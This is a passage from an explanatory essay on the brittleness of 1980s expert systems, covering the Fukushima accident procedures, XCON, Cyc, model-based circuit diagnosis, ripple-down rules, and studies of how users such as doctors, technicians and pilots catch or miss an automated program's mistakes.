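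Workers got some of the instruments working again by connecting them to car batteries. At about 9:20 that evening, a gauge at Unit 1 showed the water about 20 cm above the top of the fuel. Later analyses concluded that the fuel was probably already exposed and melting, and that the gauge read too high because heat had boiled away water inside it. A crew that correctly followed the procedure from that reading would have thought the core was still covered.

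The equipment failed in much the same way as the three pumps that share one electricity supply. Most of the ways to inject water needed electricity, as did many of the valves. Steam-driven pumps kept Units 2 and 3 cool for a time, but these later stopped, and all three cores melted. The operators knew without a diagnosis that they had to cool the cores and relieve the pressure in the containments, but they lacked the means to do it in time.

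The list of functions was also incomplete, because emergency planners had not provided for hydrogen leaking into the buildings around the containments. Overheated fuel produces hydrogen, and the designers had filled the containments with nitrogen to prevent an explosion inside them. Leaked hydrogen exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March, injuring workers and damaging the cables and hoses they had just laid to restore power and pump in seawater.

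Fukushima Daini, a plant about 12 km away, had a better outcome. The tsunami knocked out the systems that carried heat to the sea at three of its four reactors, but one power line from the grid survived and the control rooms kept their instruments. Operators could see what the reactors needed and keep water in them while workers laid about 9 km of temporary cable. All four reactors were safely cold within four days. This suggests that the approach can cope with an unforeseen cause as long as the crew still has reliable readings and some power, although Daini's much lighter damage also contributed to the better outcome.

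In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an extreme natural event that cuts off all their alternating-current power. They had to be able to cool the core, protect the containment and cool the pools that hold used fuel, so they bought portable pumps and generators. A separate order required reliable water-level gauges in the pools, because during the Fukushima accident nobody could be sure whether the pool at Unit 4 still held enough water. The pool did have enough, but fear that it had run dry diverted attention from the damaged reactors.

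## Can more rules, common sense or a model of the device close the gaps?

The emergency procedures left the hardest reasoning to trained crews. Builders of expert systems wanted programs to do more of it, and the simplest way to improve a program was to keep adding rules. Digital Equipment Corporation did this for years with a system that configured computers.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

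Digital's customers ordered computers as lists of parts, and the lists often had mistakes. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program of the same name that takes an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, works out what to change so the machine will function, and draws diagrams of how the parts fit together. Digital's factories were using R1 regularly by April 1980, and the company later renamed it XCON.

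Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. Bobrow and colleagues attribute this partly to ordinary programming methods, which made it hard to see how the pieces of a program affected one another. The first version of XCON that Digital tested, in early 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of about 4,000 parts. It made so many mistakes that Digital almost cancelled the project three times. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, XCON had about 3,500 rules. Bobrow and colleagues break down about 2,500 of the added rules by purpose.

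| What the new rules were for | Share of new rules |
|---|---|
| Major refinements to the knowledge | Somewhat under 40% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables and racks | About 15% |
| Minor improvements to the output | About 10% |

Refinements therefore account for almost half of the added rules, about 1,200. If most of these were for the original job, that job needed nearly 2,000 rules, fewer than half of which were in the prototype.

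XCON is the best evidence from the 1980s that a company could fill the gaps in a rule base by adding rules. By 1986 it was configuring over 97% of Digital's orders for VAX-11 systems, faster and more accurately than before. This saved Digital a good deal of money, because customers paid only once their machines were working.

But XCON had advantages that a medical or military system would lack. Orders arrived constantly, and a bad configuration soon came to light, for instance when a machine had to wait for a missing part. Digital assigned specific people to correct wrong part descriptions, wrong or missing rules, and input errors. The company also designed most of the parts itself, so its engineers could tell the XCON team about a new disk drive before anyone ordered one, whereas nobody gives notice of a new disease or enemy tactic.

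Even with these advantages, XCON needed constant revision. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the system had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but the team found it increasingly hard to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the whole system in it.

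Digital thought the expense worthwhile. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, draw on a decade of building a group of such systems. But if a system's rules needed changing as often as XCON's did, it would be alarming if nobody maintained them. A hospital that had bought MYCIN, for example, would have needed its own team to keep the rules up to date.

### Why a new rule can make an old one wrong

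Supporters of rule-based systems often claimed that builders could add or delete a rule without touching the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1986) argues that the program will still run after somebody adds a rule, but the existing rules may no longer be correct.

A rule that holds without exception, such as "parallel lines never meet", remains true whatever else the knowledge base contains. Problems arise with rules that have certainty factors, as most of MYCIN's did.

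Heckerman and Horvitz use three urns to explain the problem. One holds only white balls, one holds only black balls, and the third holds equal numbers of both. Somebody picks an urn at random, so the chance of getting the mixed one is one in three. A player who can't see inside draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. How strongly does a black ball suggest the mixed urn?

- If the first ball is black, it rules out the all-white urn but makes the all-black urn more likely. The chance of the mixed urn stays at one in three, so the black ball is no evidence for it at all.
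- If the first ball is white and the second is black, the urn must be the mixed one.

The rule "if the ball is black, then the urn is mixed" should therefore have a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a MYCIN-style rule can hold only one number. One number would be enough if there were only two urns and every ball were put back. Heckerman and Horvitz show that the difficulty arises whenever there are more than two competing explanations, as there usually are in medicine.

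Their other example applies this to a gap that somebody discovers later. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the way home he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and remembers that one set off the alarm before. The ringing is now much weaker evidence of a burglary.

Suppose a builder who had never thought of earthquakes wrote the rule "if the alarm rings, then there is a burglary (0.8)", and a colleague later added a rule linking the alarm to earthquakes. The burglary rule would still give 0.8, even after news of an earthquake on the radio, until somebody changed it. Similarly, a doctor who added Legionnaires' disease to a program that diagnosed pneumonia would have to recheck every rule that treated a cough and a fever as evidence of some other pneumonia, because those symptoms would now have one more possible explanation.

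Heckerman and Horvitz recommend influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the probability of the second. To add earthquakes to the diagram, someone draws an arrow from "earthquake" to "alarm". The diagram then shows that the new numbers belong in the table that gives the probability of the alarm ringing with and without each cause. This makes it much easier to add a cause correctly, but somebody still has to think of the cause.

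XCON's rules also affected one another, although it did not weigh evidence in this way. Bobrow and colleagues mention that the team sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because a new rule interacted with existing ones.

### Could a program write its own rules?

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed in his 1986 paper *Escaping Brittleness* that programs should learn their rules from experience. In his classifier systems, many simple rules compete to respond to each situation. A rule gains strength when its action leads to a reward, and it passes some of that strength back to the earlier rules that led to it. Periodically, the program replaces weak rules with new ones made by combining parts of its strongest rules. Holland modeled this last step on biological evolution.

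Such a program could find rules that no specialist had stated. If a condition can require "yes", "no" or "either" for each of 20 findings, the program has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions to choose from.

But Holland's rules could refer only to what the program's detectors measured, and the designer chose the detectors. McCarthy had pointed out the same limit in Samuel's checkers program. A classifier system also needs rewards and failures to learn from. Failures are acceptable in a game or a simulation, but not when they could damage a reactor.

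### Cyc and the plan to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat, who led the 1985 proposal for Cyc, thought that expert systems lacked general knowledge rather than specialist knowledge. When people meet something unfamiliar, they use what they know about the world in general or compare it with something similar in another field, but expert systems could do neither.

Lenat liked to illustrate this with a program that diagnoses skin diseases. *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, the slides for his 2019 talk, includes a version in which the program asks whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere, then concludes with 92.71% certainty that the patient has measles. As Lenat had long told the story, the patient was a rusty old car. The answers about the spots were accurate, but the program had no rule that cars don't catch measles,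 because no doctor would think to mention it.

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His team planned to write down, just once, the everyday knowledge that people share, so that every later expert system could use it. Lenat predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge to start from, it would learn most of the rest by reading and doing its own experiments. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

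Lenat's slides include an example of the kind of reasoning he wanted. A user searches a picture library for "someone smiling". One picture has a caption about a man helping his daughter take her first step, which has no words in common with the search. Cyc can connect them in four steps:

1. Taking a first step is a milestone.
2. Parents love their children.
3. People are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone.
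4. Happy people smile.

The same approach might have helped with McCarthy's cholera patient. A program with general knowledge about how much water people need and how long they survive without it could have compared that survival time with the two weeks the tetracycline would take. The approach might also have helped with the California windstorm. Cyc would already have terms for wind, soil and dust, so a doctor could mention the storm without waiting for a programmer to add them.

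Even with the right terms, the program would need a doctor to mention the storm, and it would then have to pick out the few relevant facts from millions of others. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into contexts, so that something true in a novel need not contradict something true in the world. By 2019 it also used about 1,100 special-purpose reasoning programs to speed up the search.

By Lenat's figures, Cyc had about 24.5 million rules in 2019, after 35 years of work that cost $200 million. The project had taken 2,000 person-years, which matched his higher estimate from 1986. The number of rules was about 100 times his original minimum, and the team was still adding more.

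His best evidence that the general knowledge was useful came from the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to find patients who met the requirements for clinical trials. The team had to add about 120,000 items of knowledge, only 0.5% of the total. In one set of 1,879 statements that Cyc used to answer a question, 1,790 (95%) had been in the system for years. This suggests that much of what Cyc's builders wrote for one purpose was useful for another, which was central to their plan. The figures do not show how often the answers were right, or whether a simpler program would have done as well. They are also weak evidence about brittleness, because the team had prepared Cyc for these questions.

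Outsiders have mostly been unable to check Cyc for themselves. Stephen Wolfram, who had built a large store of curated knowledge in the question-answering system Wolfram Alpha, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but admits he never managed to use it. He thought Cyc had shown the need to go beyond logic.

Liu gives a harsher verdict in *Obituary for Cyc* (April 2025), an essay based on archival research, concluding that the project failed. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon begin to learn for itself, but it never did. Liu found that the known commercial applications used standard methods like those other companies sold, and that Cyc had never taken part in a public benchmark. But Cycorp, which took over the project in the mid-1990s, survived for decades, so its customers evidently found something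 worth paying for.

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, are more cautious. Their paper came out of a workshop of over 50 researchers, and people who had worked on Cyc helped write it. In 1995 Lenat had asked how far users would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and Chaudhri and colleagues think the question is still open. They point out that there has been great progress on many of the uses originally planned for Cyc, including machine translation and speech understanding, through other means such as neural networks and simpler stores of facts. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, also perform well on many tasks that need everyday knowledge.

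Chaudhri and colleagues still want a large store of knowledge that people can inspect and verify. It could help robot designers, for example, who have to write the everyday knowledge their machines need from scratch for each project. But the researchers want the store to be open and built by many groups, partly because Cyc's owners restricted access to their system. The free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the full knowledge base.

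Nobody has shown that common-sense knowledge is useless against brittleness, and the measles example strongly suggests that it can help. But no published test of Lenat's central claim has compared an expert system with and without Cyc on cases its builders had not foreseen. After 40 years and $200 million, the lack of such a test counts against the project.

### Finding a fault from the design

A device such as a circuit is easier to model, because engineers already have a complete drawing of it. In model-based diagnosis, a program uses the drawing to predict what the device should do, compares the prediction with what the device actually does, and works out which parts could have caused the difference. The research program Sophie worked broadly in this way. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), by Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, set out a general method that could also handle several faults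 at once. Their standard example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders.

The circuit has five inputs, here 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The third input goes to two of the multipliers.

| Part | What it receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | First and third inputs (3 and 2) | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Second and fourth inputs (2 and 3) | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Third and fifth inputs (2 and 3) | 6 |
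| Adder A1 | Results of M1 and M2 | 12 |
| Adder A2 | Results of M2 and M3 | 12 |

The two adders provide the outputs, which should both be 12. A technician measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2. The program looks for conflict sets, which are groups of parts that can't all be working.

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, the first output would be 6 + 6 = 12. It is 10, so at least one of the three is faulty, and together they form a conflict set.

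The other takes more reasoning because it uses the output that looks correct. Suppose M3 and A2 work. M3 then produces 6, and A2 adds this to M2's result to get 12, so M2's result must be 6, whether or not M2 works. If M1 and A1 also work, the first output must be 6 + 6 = 12. But it is 10, so at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 is faulty.

A diagnosis must include at least one part from each conflict set. It is minimal if none of its parts can be left out. Four diagnoses are minimal.

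| Faulty parts | How they could produce 10 and 12 |
|---|---|
| M1 | M1 produces 4 instead of 6 |
| A1 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 produces 4 and M3 produces 8 |
| M2 and A2 | M2 produces 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |

M2 cannot be the only faulty part. It would have to produce 4 to make the first output 10, and the second output would then be 4 + 6 = 10 as well.

The program can also rank the diagnoses. If each part fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, each of the two pairs is about 100 times less likely than either single fault. The pairs also require a coincidence, because the second fault has to cancel the effect of the first exactly. A sensible next step is to measure the wire between M1 and A1, where a reading of 4 would point to M1 and a reading of 6 would make A1 the most likely fault.

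The program never needed a list of possible faults. Its model describes only what each part does when it works, so a multiplier counts as faulty whenever its result is wrong, whether the cause is a manufacturing defect, a lightning strike or spilt coffee. For a rule-based program, somebody would have to foresee each fault and write down its symptoms. If engineers redesigned the circuit, they would also have to revise those rules, whereas a model-based program would need only the new drawing.

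Like the symptom-based procedures for reactors, the method can handle unforeseen causes because it doesn't require anyone to identify the cause. That suits electronics, since a technician who knows which part is faulty can replace it without finding out why it failed. It suits medicine much less well, because a doctor usually needs to know the cause to choose a treatment, and nobody has a complete model of the human body to work from.

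### A fault that is missing from the drawing

The method still assumes that the drawing is right. In *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (1984), Randall Davis, who later spoke for the builders on the 1985 panel, examined what happens when the drawing is wrong. One of his examples was a bridge fault, in which a stray drop of solder joins two wires that should be separate.

A bridge in the circuit above could produce the same readings. In binary, 6 is 110, meaning one four, one two and no ones. Three wires carry these digits from M1 to A1. Suppose solder joins the wire for the twos to the wire for the ones. In many circuits of the time, if one of two joined wires was meant to carry a 0, both carried 0. A1 then receives 100, which is 4. It correctly adds 4 and 6 to get 10, while the second output remains 12.

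All five parts are working, which is the one possibility the program ruled out at the start. Its diagnosis will be that M1 or A1 is faulty. If the technician measures the wires between M1 and A1, the reading will be 4, which seems to prove that M1 is faulty. But after the technician replaces M1, the reading is still 4.

The program's mistake was to assume, without stating it, that M1's result reaches A1 unchanged. Its reasoning was valid for the circuit in the drawing, but the real board had solder that the drawing didn't show. Smith's argument that a proof covers only the model applies here too.

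Davis designed the program to drop its assumptions one at a time. It first assumed that the wiring matched the drawing and that a single part had failed. If no single part could explain all the readings, it dropped the assumption about the wiring and looked for solder bridges. For this it needed a second description, showing where the wires and pins were on the board, because wires that are far apart in the circuit diagram can be side by side on the board. The layout also greatly reduces the search. A board with 100 wires has 4,950 pairs that solder might join, but if the wires run side by side in a single row, only 99 pairs are neighbours.

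This worked for bridges because Davis had anticipated them. Parts can also affect each other in other ways, such as through heat, vibration or electrical interference. Davis recognised that a program that allowed for every possible influence could not rule anything out, which would make it useless for diagnosis, while one that left some out would miss the faults they caused. He suggested starting with the simplest and most likely kinds of fault and adding others only when those failed to explain the symptoms. A program that does this can handle many unlisted faults, but only if they act through a kind of connection it already includes.

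Model-based diagnosis nevertheless has one clear advantage over rules like MYCIN's, which is that it makes predictions that readings can contradict. When the technician has installed a multiplier known to work and the reading is still 4, the program can report that there is an error in its model of the circuit. MYCIN made no predictions, so it could not detect errors this way. But in this example the warning comes only after the program has identified a working part as faulty.

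### Programs that warn about unfamiliar cases

Paul Compton and other researchers in Australia tried to make rule-based systems detect their own limits. They used ripple-down rules, a type of expert system that handles corrections differently from XCON. When the program gets a case wrong, the specialist leaves the old rule alone and picks out a feature that distinguishes this case from the one that prompted the old rule. The program adds the difference as an exception, which applies only to cases that reach the old rule.

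For example, a rule might give every patient with a certain rash the same diagnosis. If that diagnosis is wrong for a patient who also has leukaemia, the specialist selects leukaemia as the difference and enters the right one. Patients without leukaemia still get the original diagnosis.

The method seems to make maintenance much easier. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analyses several years of records from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells such systems. Specialists kept adding knowledge for years, and could do so very quickly however large or old the knowledge base was. XCON, by contrast, became harder to change as it grew, although it did a different job.

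However, somebody has to notice the errors first. Specialists had to check every conclusion, and as a system improved they spent more of their time confirming correct answers. In 1996 Compton and his colleagues tried to reduce this work by having the program give a warning when a new case differed too much from earlier cases that had followed the same path through its rules.

Richard Dazeley and Byeong-Ho Kang report that method's best result in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004). The program got 2.6% of cases wrong. It gave warnings on 17% of cases, and these included about 92% of the errors. In 1,000 cases, it would make 26 errors, flagging 24 and missing two, and give about 146 false alarms. The specialist would have to check 170 cases instead of all 1,000.

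Dazeley and Kang developed a different method, which did not need to store every case. It works as follows:

1. The program applies its rules to a case. Several rules may apply at once, and each may lead to a separate conclusion.
2. It passes the list of rules that applied to a small neural network, which produces a number expressing confidence in the result.
3. A low number triggers a warning, and the specialist checks the case.
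4. If the specialist accepts the conclusion, the network learns to give that combination of rules a higher number. If the specialist corrects it, the program adds the new rule and the network learns the new combination.

Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, this number depends on the program's record with this combination of rules, so it can be low even when every rule involved is sound. If a patient's symptoms matched three familiar rules that had never applied together, the program would probably issue a warning.

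Dazeley and Kang tested the method on randomly generated cases instead of real patients, and used a program to simulate the specialist. This program had randomly chosen weights for how much each feature counted towards each conclusion, and it used them to judge the answers and write new rules. It checked every case, including those without a warning, so the researchers could count the errors that the warnings missed. The warnings caught 97.73% of the errors, and after 5,000 cases false alarms had fallen to 6.8%.

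These figures look better than those from 1996, but Dazeley and Kang say the two sets of results are not directly comparable, and they call their own test preliminary. They also assumed that the specialist was always consistent and that the task never changed. Real specialists disagree with each other, as MYCIN's judges did, and about half of XCON's rules changed every year.

A more basic limitation of the test was that the simulated specialist judged each case using only the features available to the program's rules. Errors could come from a missing or wrong rule, but not from a feature the program had no term for. The method would not have helped with the California windstorm, because a patient from a dust-covered town would give the same answers as many people the program had already diagnosed correctly. The network would produce the same high number, and the program would give no warning.

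## Do the people using an expert system catch its mistakes?

When an expert system gives a wrong answer without warning, only the person reading it can stop the mistake. Builders relied on users to do this. MYCIN recommended drugs but a doctor prescribed them, and DARPA's planners left most important decisions in the cockpit to the pilot. This works only if users can tell bad answers from good ones, and in the mid-1980s very little research had examined whether they could.

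### Collecting data and filtering answers

Programs like MYCIN prompted the user for information and then offered a solution, which the user could accept or override. David Woods, a psychologist at Westinghouse's research centre in Pittsburgh, argued in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) that this left the user with two jobs, collecting data for the program and filtering out its bad solutions. Designers had given a lot of thought to data collection but very little to how users would filter out bad solutions.

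They also tended to treat doctors' reluctance to use a program as a separate problem from the quality of its advice. Woods quotes a 1983 proposal to let doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. With such a program, a doctor in January 1978 could have typed in the California windstorm and received a diagnosis that didn't account for it.

Woods's main worry was that users had responsibility without much authority. A doctor answers for what happens to the patient, but can only accept or reject the program's solution. If a doctor expects more blame for wrongly overriding the program than for wrongly following it, the safest course is never to override it. Other users may protect themselves by finding reasons to reject everything, and neither kind of user is separating the program's good solutions from its bad ones. By contrast, doctors who refer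 a patient to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility.

Certainty factors did not make the user's job much easier. Woods points out that such numbers usually only rank the options, although they look like measurements. A user might assume the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 means the same as the gap between 0.4 and 0.2. The user also has to decide whether to act on the most likely diagnosis or a less likely one that would be more dangerous to miss.

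Explanations such as MYCIN's replies to WHY could help users catch mistakes, but Woods had met commercial developers who were reluctant to provide them. Some feared that competitors could copy a system from a series of printed rules. Others feared that technicians who learned to diagnose faults from the explanations would leave and compete with their old employer.

### Losing the practice needed to judge

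People need some expertise to recognise a bad answer, and they acquire and keep it by solving problems themselves. Woods asked how they would do so once a program solved most of the problems for them. He quotes a description of engineers who used a program to lay out the wiring of a chip. When the program left five wires unconnected, the engineers had to connect them without knowing why it had put anything where it did, so they had to rethink the whole layout.

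Woods had no measurements of lost skill, and experiments lasting a few hours cannot provide any. Some evidence has since come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland before and after they introduced a program that highlights possible growths on the screen. In examinations carried out without the program, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

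This program had learned from images instead of following written rules, but Woods's argument applies to both kinds of program. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

### How many mistakes get through?

Suppose a program gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the user rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The user catches 60 mistakes, misses 40, and rejects 90 right answers.

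This improves on the program alone only if the user solves enough of the rejected cases. The program would have been right 900 times by itself. The user has accepted 810 right answers and rejected 150 answers, so the user must solve at least 90 of those 150 cases unaided, or 60%, to match the program. A user who has lost the skill to do that makes the results worse. Woods cites a mathematical analysis by Robinson and Sorkin, which also found that a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone.

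Now suppose that a new disease, or a new type of equipment, raises the number of wrong answers to 300.

| Situation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers, of which the user rejects 60% | 40 | 90 | 4.7% |
| 300 wrong answers, of which the user rejects 60% | 120 | 70 | 16% |
| 300 wrong answers, of which the user rejects 30% | 210 | 70 | 25% |

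In the second row the user is just as good at spotting mistakes as before, but three times as many get through. The third row assumes that mistakes on unanticipated cases are harder to spot, as they may be, because the user may know as little about the new disease as the builders did. Such mistakes can also be easier to spot. Most doctors, for example, would notice what was missing from MYCIN's advice on cholera.

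A moderately skilled user also improves the results most when the program does badly, even though more mistakes get through. If the program gives 300 wrong answers, it is right 700 times on its own. A user with the habits in the second row accepts 630 of those right answers and rejects 250 answers in total, so the user matches the program by solving 70 of the 250 rejected cases, or 28%.

Telling users to be more careful is not enough. Woods treats filtering as a signal detection problem, in which performance depends on how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence the user wants before rejecting an answer. A warning to be careful changes only the second. If 100 of a program's 1,000 answers are wrong, a more suspicious user might reject 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Only 20 wrong answers would get through, but the user would throw away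 270 right ones. To let fewer wrong answers through and throw away fewer right ones, the user needs information that the program has not used, or more skill.

### Technicians and a fault-finding program

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians using an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system followed the usual design, in which the program directed the tests and the technician carried them out and reported the results.

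The work often departed from what the designers had planned. Technicians met faults outside the program's competence and special conditions it did not allow for. Some of its instructions left out necessary details, and they had to recover from errors made earlier in a session. Technicians who merely supplied data could not have handled these problems, which took substantial knowledge and active participation. Crews in reactor simulators later had to go beyond their written procedures in a similar way.

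These observations undermine a common argument for expert systems, that they would let less skilled people do skilled work. A program that needs a skilled user whenever something unusual happens can save a specialist time on routine faults but can't replace the specialist.

### A photocopier that misread its users

Even finding the right button can depend on the assumptions built into a program about its user. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had also helped write the 1984 assessment of DARPA's plan, filmed people at Xerox using a large photocopier for the first time. The copier had a computerised "expert help system" to guide them. Suchman compared what the users did and said with what the machine could detect.

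The help system worked as follows:

1. It asked what the user wanted to copy and what the copies should be like.
2. It used the answers to choose a plan, which was a fixed sequence of steps.
3. It displayed the instructions for the next part of the plan. The last instruction on each display was always an action that the machine could detect, such as closing a cover.
4. When it detected that action, it assumed that the user had followed all the instructions on the display, and moved on to the next one.

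The machine could not detect whether the user had found the right part or understood an instruction. If someone misunderstood an earlier instruction on a display but carried out the last one, the next display appeared as usual. This looked to the user like confirmation that everything so far was correct.

The system avoided repeating itself by working backwards from the last step of the plan until it found a step whose conditions were already met, then giving instructions from there. Somebody making a second set of copies would not have to read about steps that were still in place from the first. But the machine responded only to its own state, so a user who started again because the first copies were wrong would get the same instructions as a satisfied user who wanted more, if both left the machine in the same state.

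Suchman contrasts this with conversation, in which people constantly check whether they have understood each other. In one recorded consultation, a doctor asks whether the patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no and adds that their feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor realises that the patient has misunderstood the word and explains that it means a very fast heartbeat. The answer is still no, but another patient with the same misunderstanding might have had palpitations. A program that accepted only yes or no would have recorded the first "no", and the misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed.

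When nobody notices a misunderstanding at the time, people can carry on for a while as if all is well and then struggle to trace what went wrong. Suchman found an example of this between the copier and its users. Her study covers first-time users of one machine, so it doesn't give an error rate, and people who used the copier every day would probably learn how it responds. But the study does show that an alert user can still miss a mistake because the machine's normal response hides it.

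### Pilots who received a poor route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a test of what skilled users do with a bad suggestion. The 30 pilots in the study came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot learned to use a program for changing a flight's route after take-off, then worked through four cases with bad weather ahead. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program.

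The program searched for the shortest route within set limits on turbulence and rain, so it was not a rule-based expert system. Like those systems, though, it was brittle because of what its designers had left out. It had no way to reason about a forecast that might be wrong, so it treated forecasts as certain.

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The strictest limits produced an eastern route that ran between two severe storms, which could have grown and merged. The researchers considered this a poor choice and thought a western route was much better.

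| Version of the program | How the pilot got a route | Pilots who chose the poor route, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Drew it from point to point, while the program calculated fuel, time and altitude | 1 |
| On request | Drew it, or set limits and asked the program for the shortest route within them | 3 |
| Automatic | Saw the program's route at the start, and could then use either of the other methods | 4 |

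With so few pilots, these numbers are weak evidence on their own. If the version made no difference, a gap as large as one versus four, in this direction, would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. But the first case shows a much clearer difference in the same direction. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program, 18 accepted the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to a storm. Of the ten who drew their own routes, only two chose that one, and six stayed further from the storm.

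This seems to be because each version led the pilots to look at different things. Those who drew a route had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where they could turn past the storm. They could then see how close the turn would take them, and some asked what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Pilots given a finished route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable in this case, so nobody made a mistake, but judging a route mostly from the wider map could be dangerous in another.

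Pilots in the automatic group did not simply trust the computer. In the third case, nine of them explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group that could ask for a route. Several tried the western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it. They then went back to the program's eastern route without examining its risks as closely. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

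Layton and colleagues therefore think that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. The program's suggestion gave the pilots something to fall back on when they found a fault in an alternative. If so, advising them to check the program's work would not have helped much, since they were already checking a lot.

Pilots who got no suggestions also chose poor routes sometimes. In the second case, a route south of a storm looked attractive on the weather map but had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes took it, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. All but one of the other 20 pilots went north. In the third case, one pilot in the sketching group flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. That pilot had picked one leg at a time without comparing whole routes.

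In three of the four cases, the program's routes were good and usually saved effort or fuel, but in the fourth its help was probably harmful. An airline that looked only at average fuel consumption could easily conclude that the automatic version was best.

### Does it help to see the suggestion later?

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports results for 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It concludes that showing people a suggestion while they are still working out the problem can change how they understand the situation and judge the alternatives. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the program may already have influenced that person's view of the problem.

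If early suggestions are harmful, showing them later might reduce the damage. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder note in *Weasel* that the effect appeared smaller when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. The 1997 paper also suggested showing several solutions at once, or having the computer criticise a solution the user had already produced, but did not test either idea.

Weasel, a program for military planners, takes the first of these approaches. It lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given the planners' assumptions about the enemy's position, strength and habits. The planners can see these assumptions on the screen and switch some of them off, such as the one that the enemy will cover every road. Hayes and colleagues had noticed that even experts held on to assumptions after the situation had changed, and showing the assumptions addresses this weakness.

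But every arrangement on Weasel's list fits the assumptions still switched on. Planners also have to consider arrangements that contradict the intelligence reports and would be very dangerous, and the program did not help with those. Several suggestions are better than one only if at least one suits the case, and in an unanticipated case they may all have the same gap.

### Criticising the user's answer

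In a critiquing system, the user solves the problem first and the program comments on the solution. ONCOCIN's developers at Stanford adapted their cancer program into a critiquing system in the early 1980s. Doctors entered the treatment they intended to give, and the program commented if the treatment differed significantly from its own recommendation.

Woods favoured this approach partly because of research by Alty and Coombs on advisers who helped university staff and students use computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and announced a solution, much as an expert system did. This usually solved a problem, but often not the person's actual problem. In the better sessions, both people helped work out what the problem was.

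A critic can also be useful with much less knowledge than a program needs to find the answer itself. A report by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critics for open-ended fields where nobody could put all the relevant knowledge into a program. For instance, a program whose only rule is that tetracycline discolours children's teeth can warn a doctor who is about to prescribe it to a six-year-old, even though it can't diagnose the child.

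In *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested a critiquing program with blood-bank staff. Before a transfusion, staff must identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donated blood. They do this by comparing the patient's test results with a table and ruling out antibodies one by one. The program let them do this on a screen and interrupted when they made an error or skipped a check. A comparison group used the same screen without the criticism.

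The staff who received criticism made fewer wrong identifications on the cases the program was designed for. On a case for which the program's knowledge was inadequate, they did no worse than the others. This is a better result than the flight planners had when they were given a bad suggestion, but the two studies used different people, tasks and kinds of error, so part of the difference may not be due to the design.

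There are good reasons to expect critics to do better on cases outside a program's competence. The table compares the two designs when the program's own answer is wrong.

| What the user would have decided alone | If the program gives its answer first | If the program criticises the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | The wrong answer may influence how the user sees the case | The user receives a mistaken objection, but already has reasons to set against it |
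| A different wrong answer | The user may exchange one mistake for another | The objection may prompt the user to think again |
| The same wrong answer | The user sees the agreement as confirmation | The program makes no objection, and the user may take this as approval |

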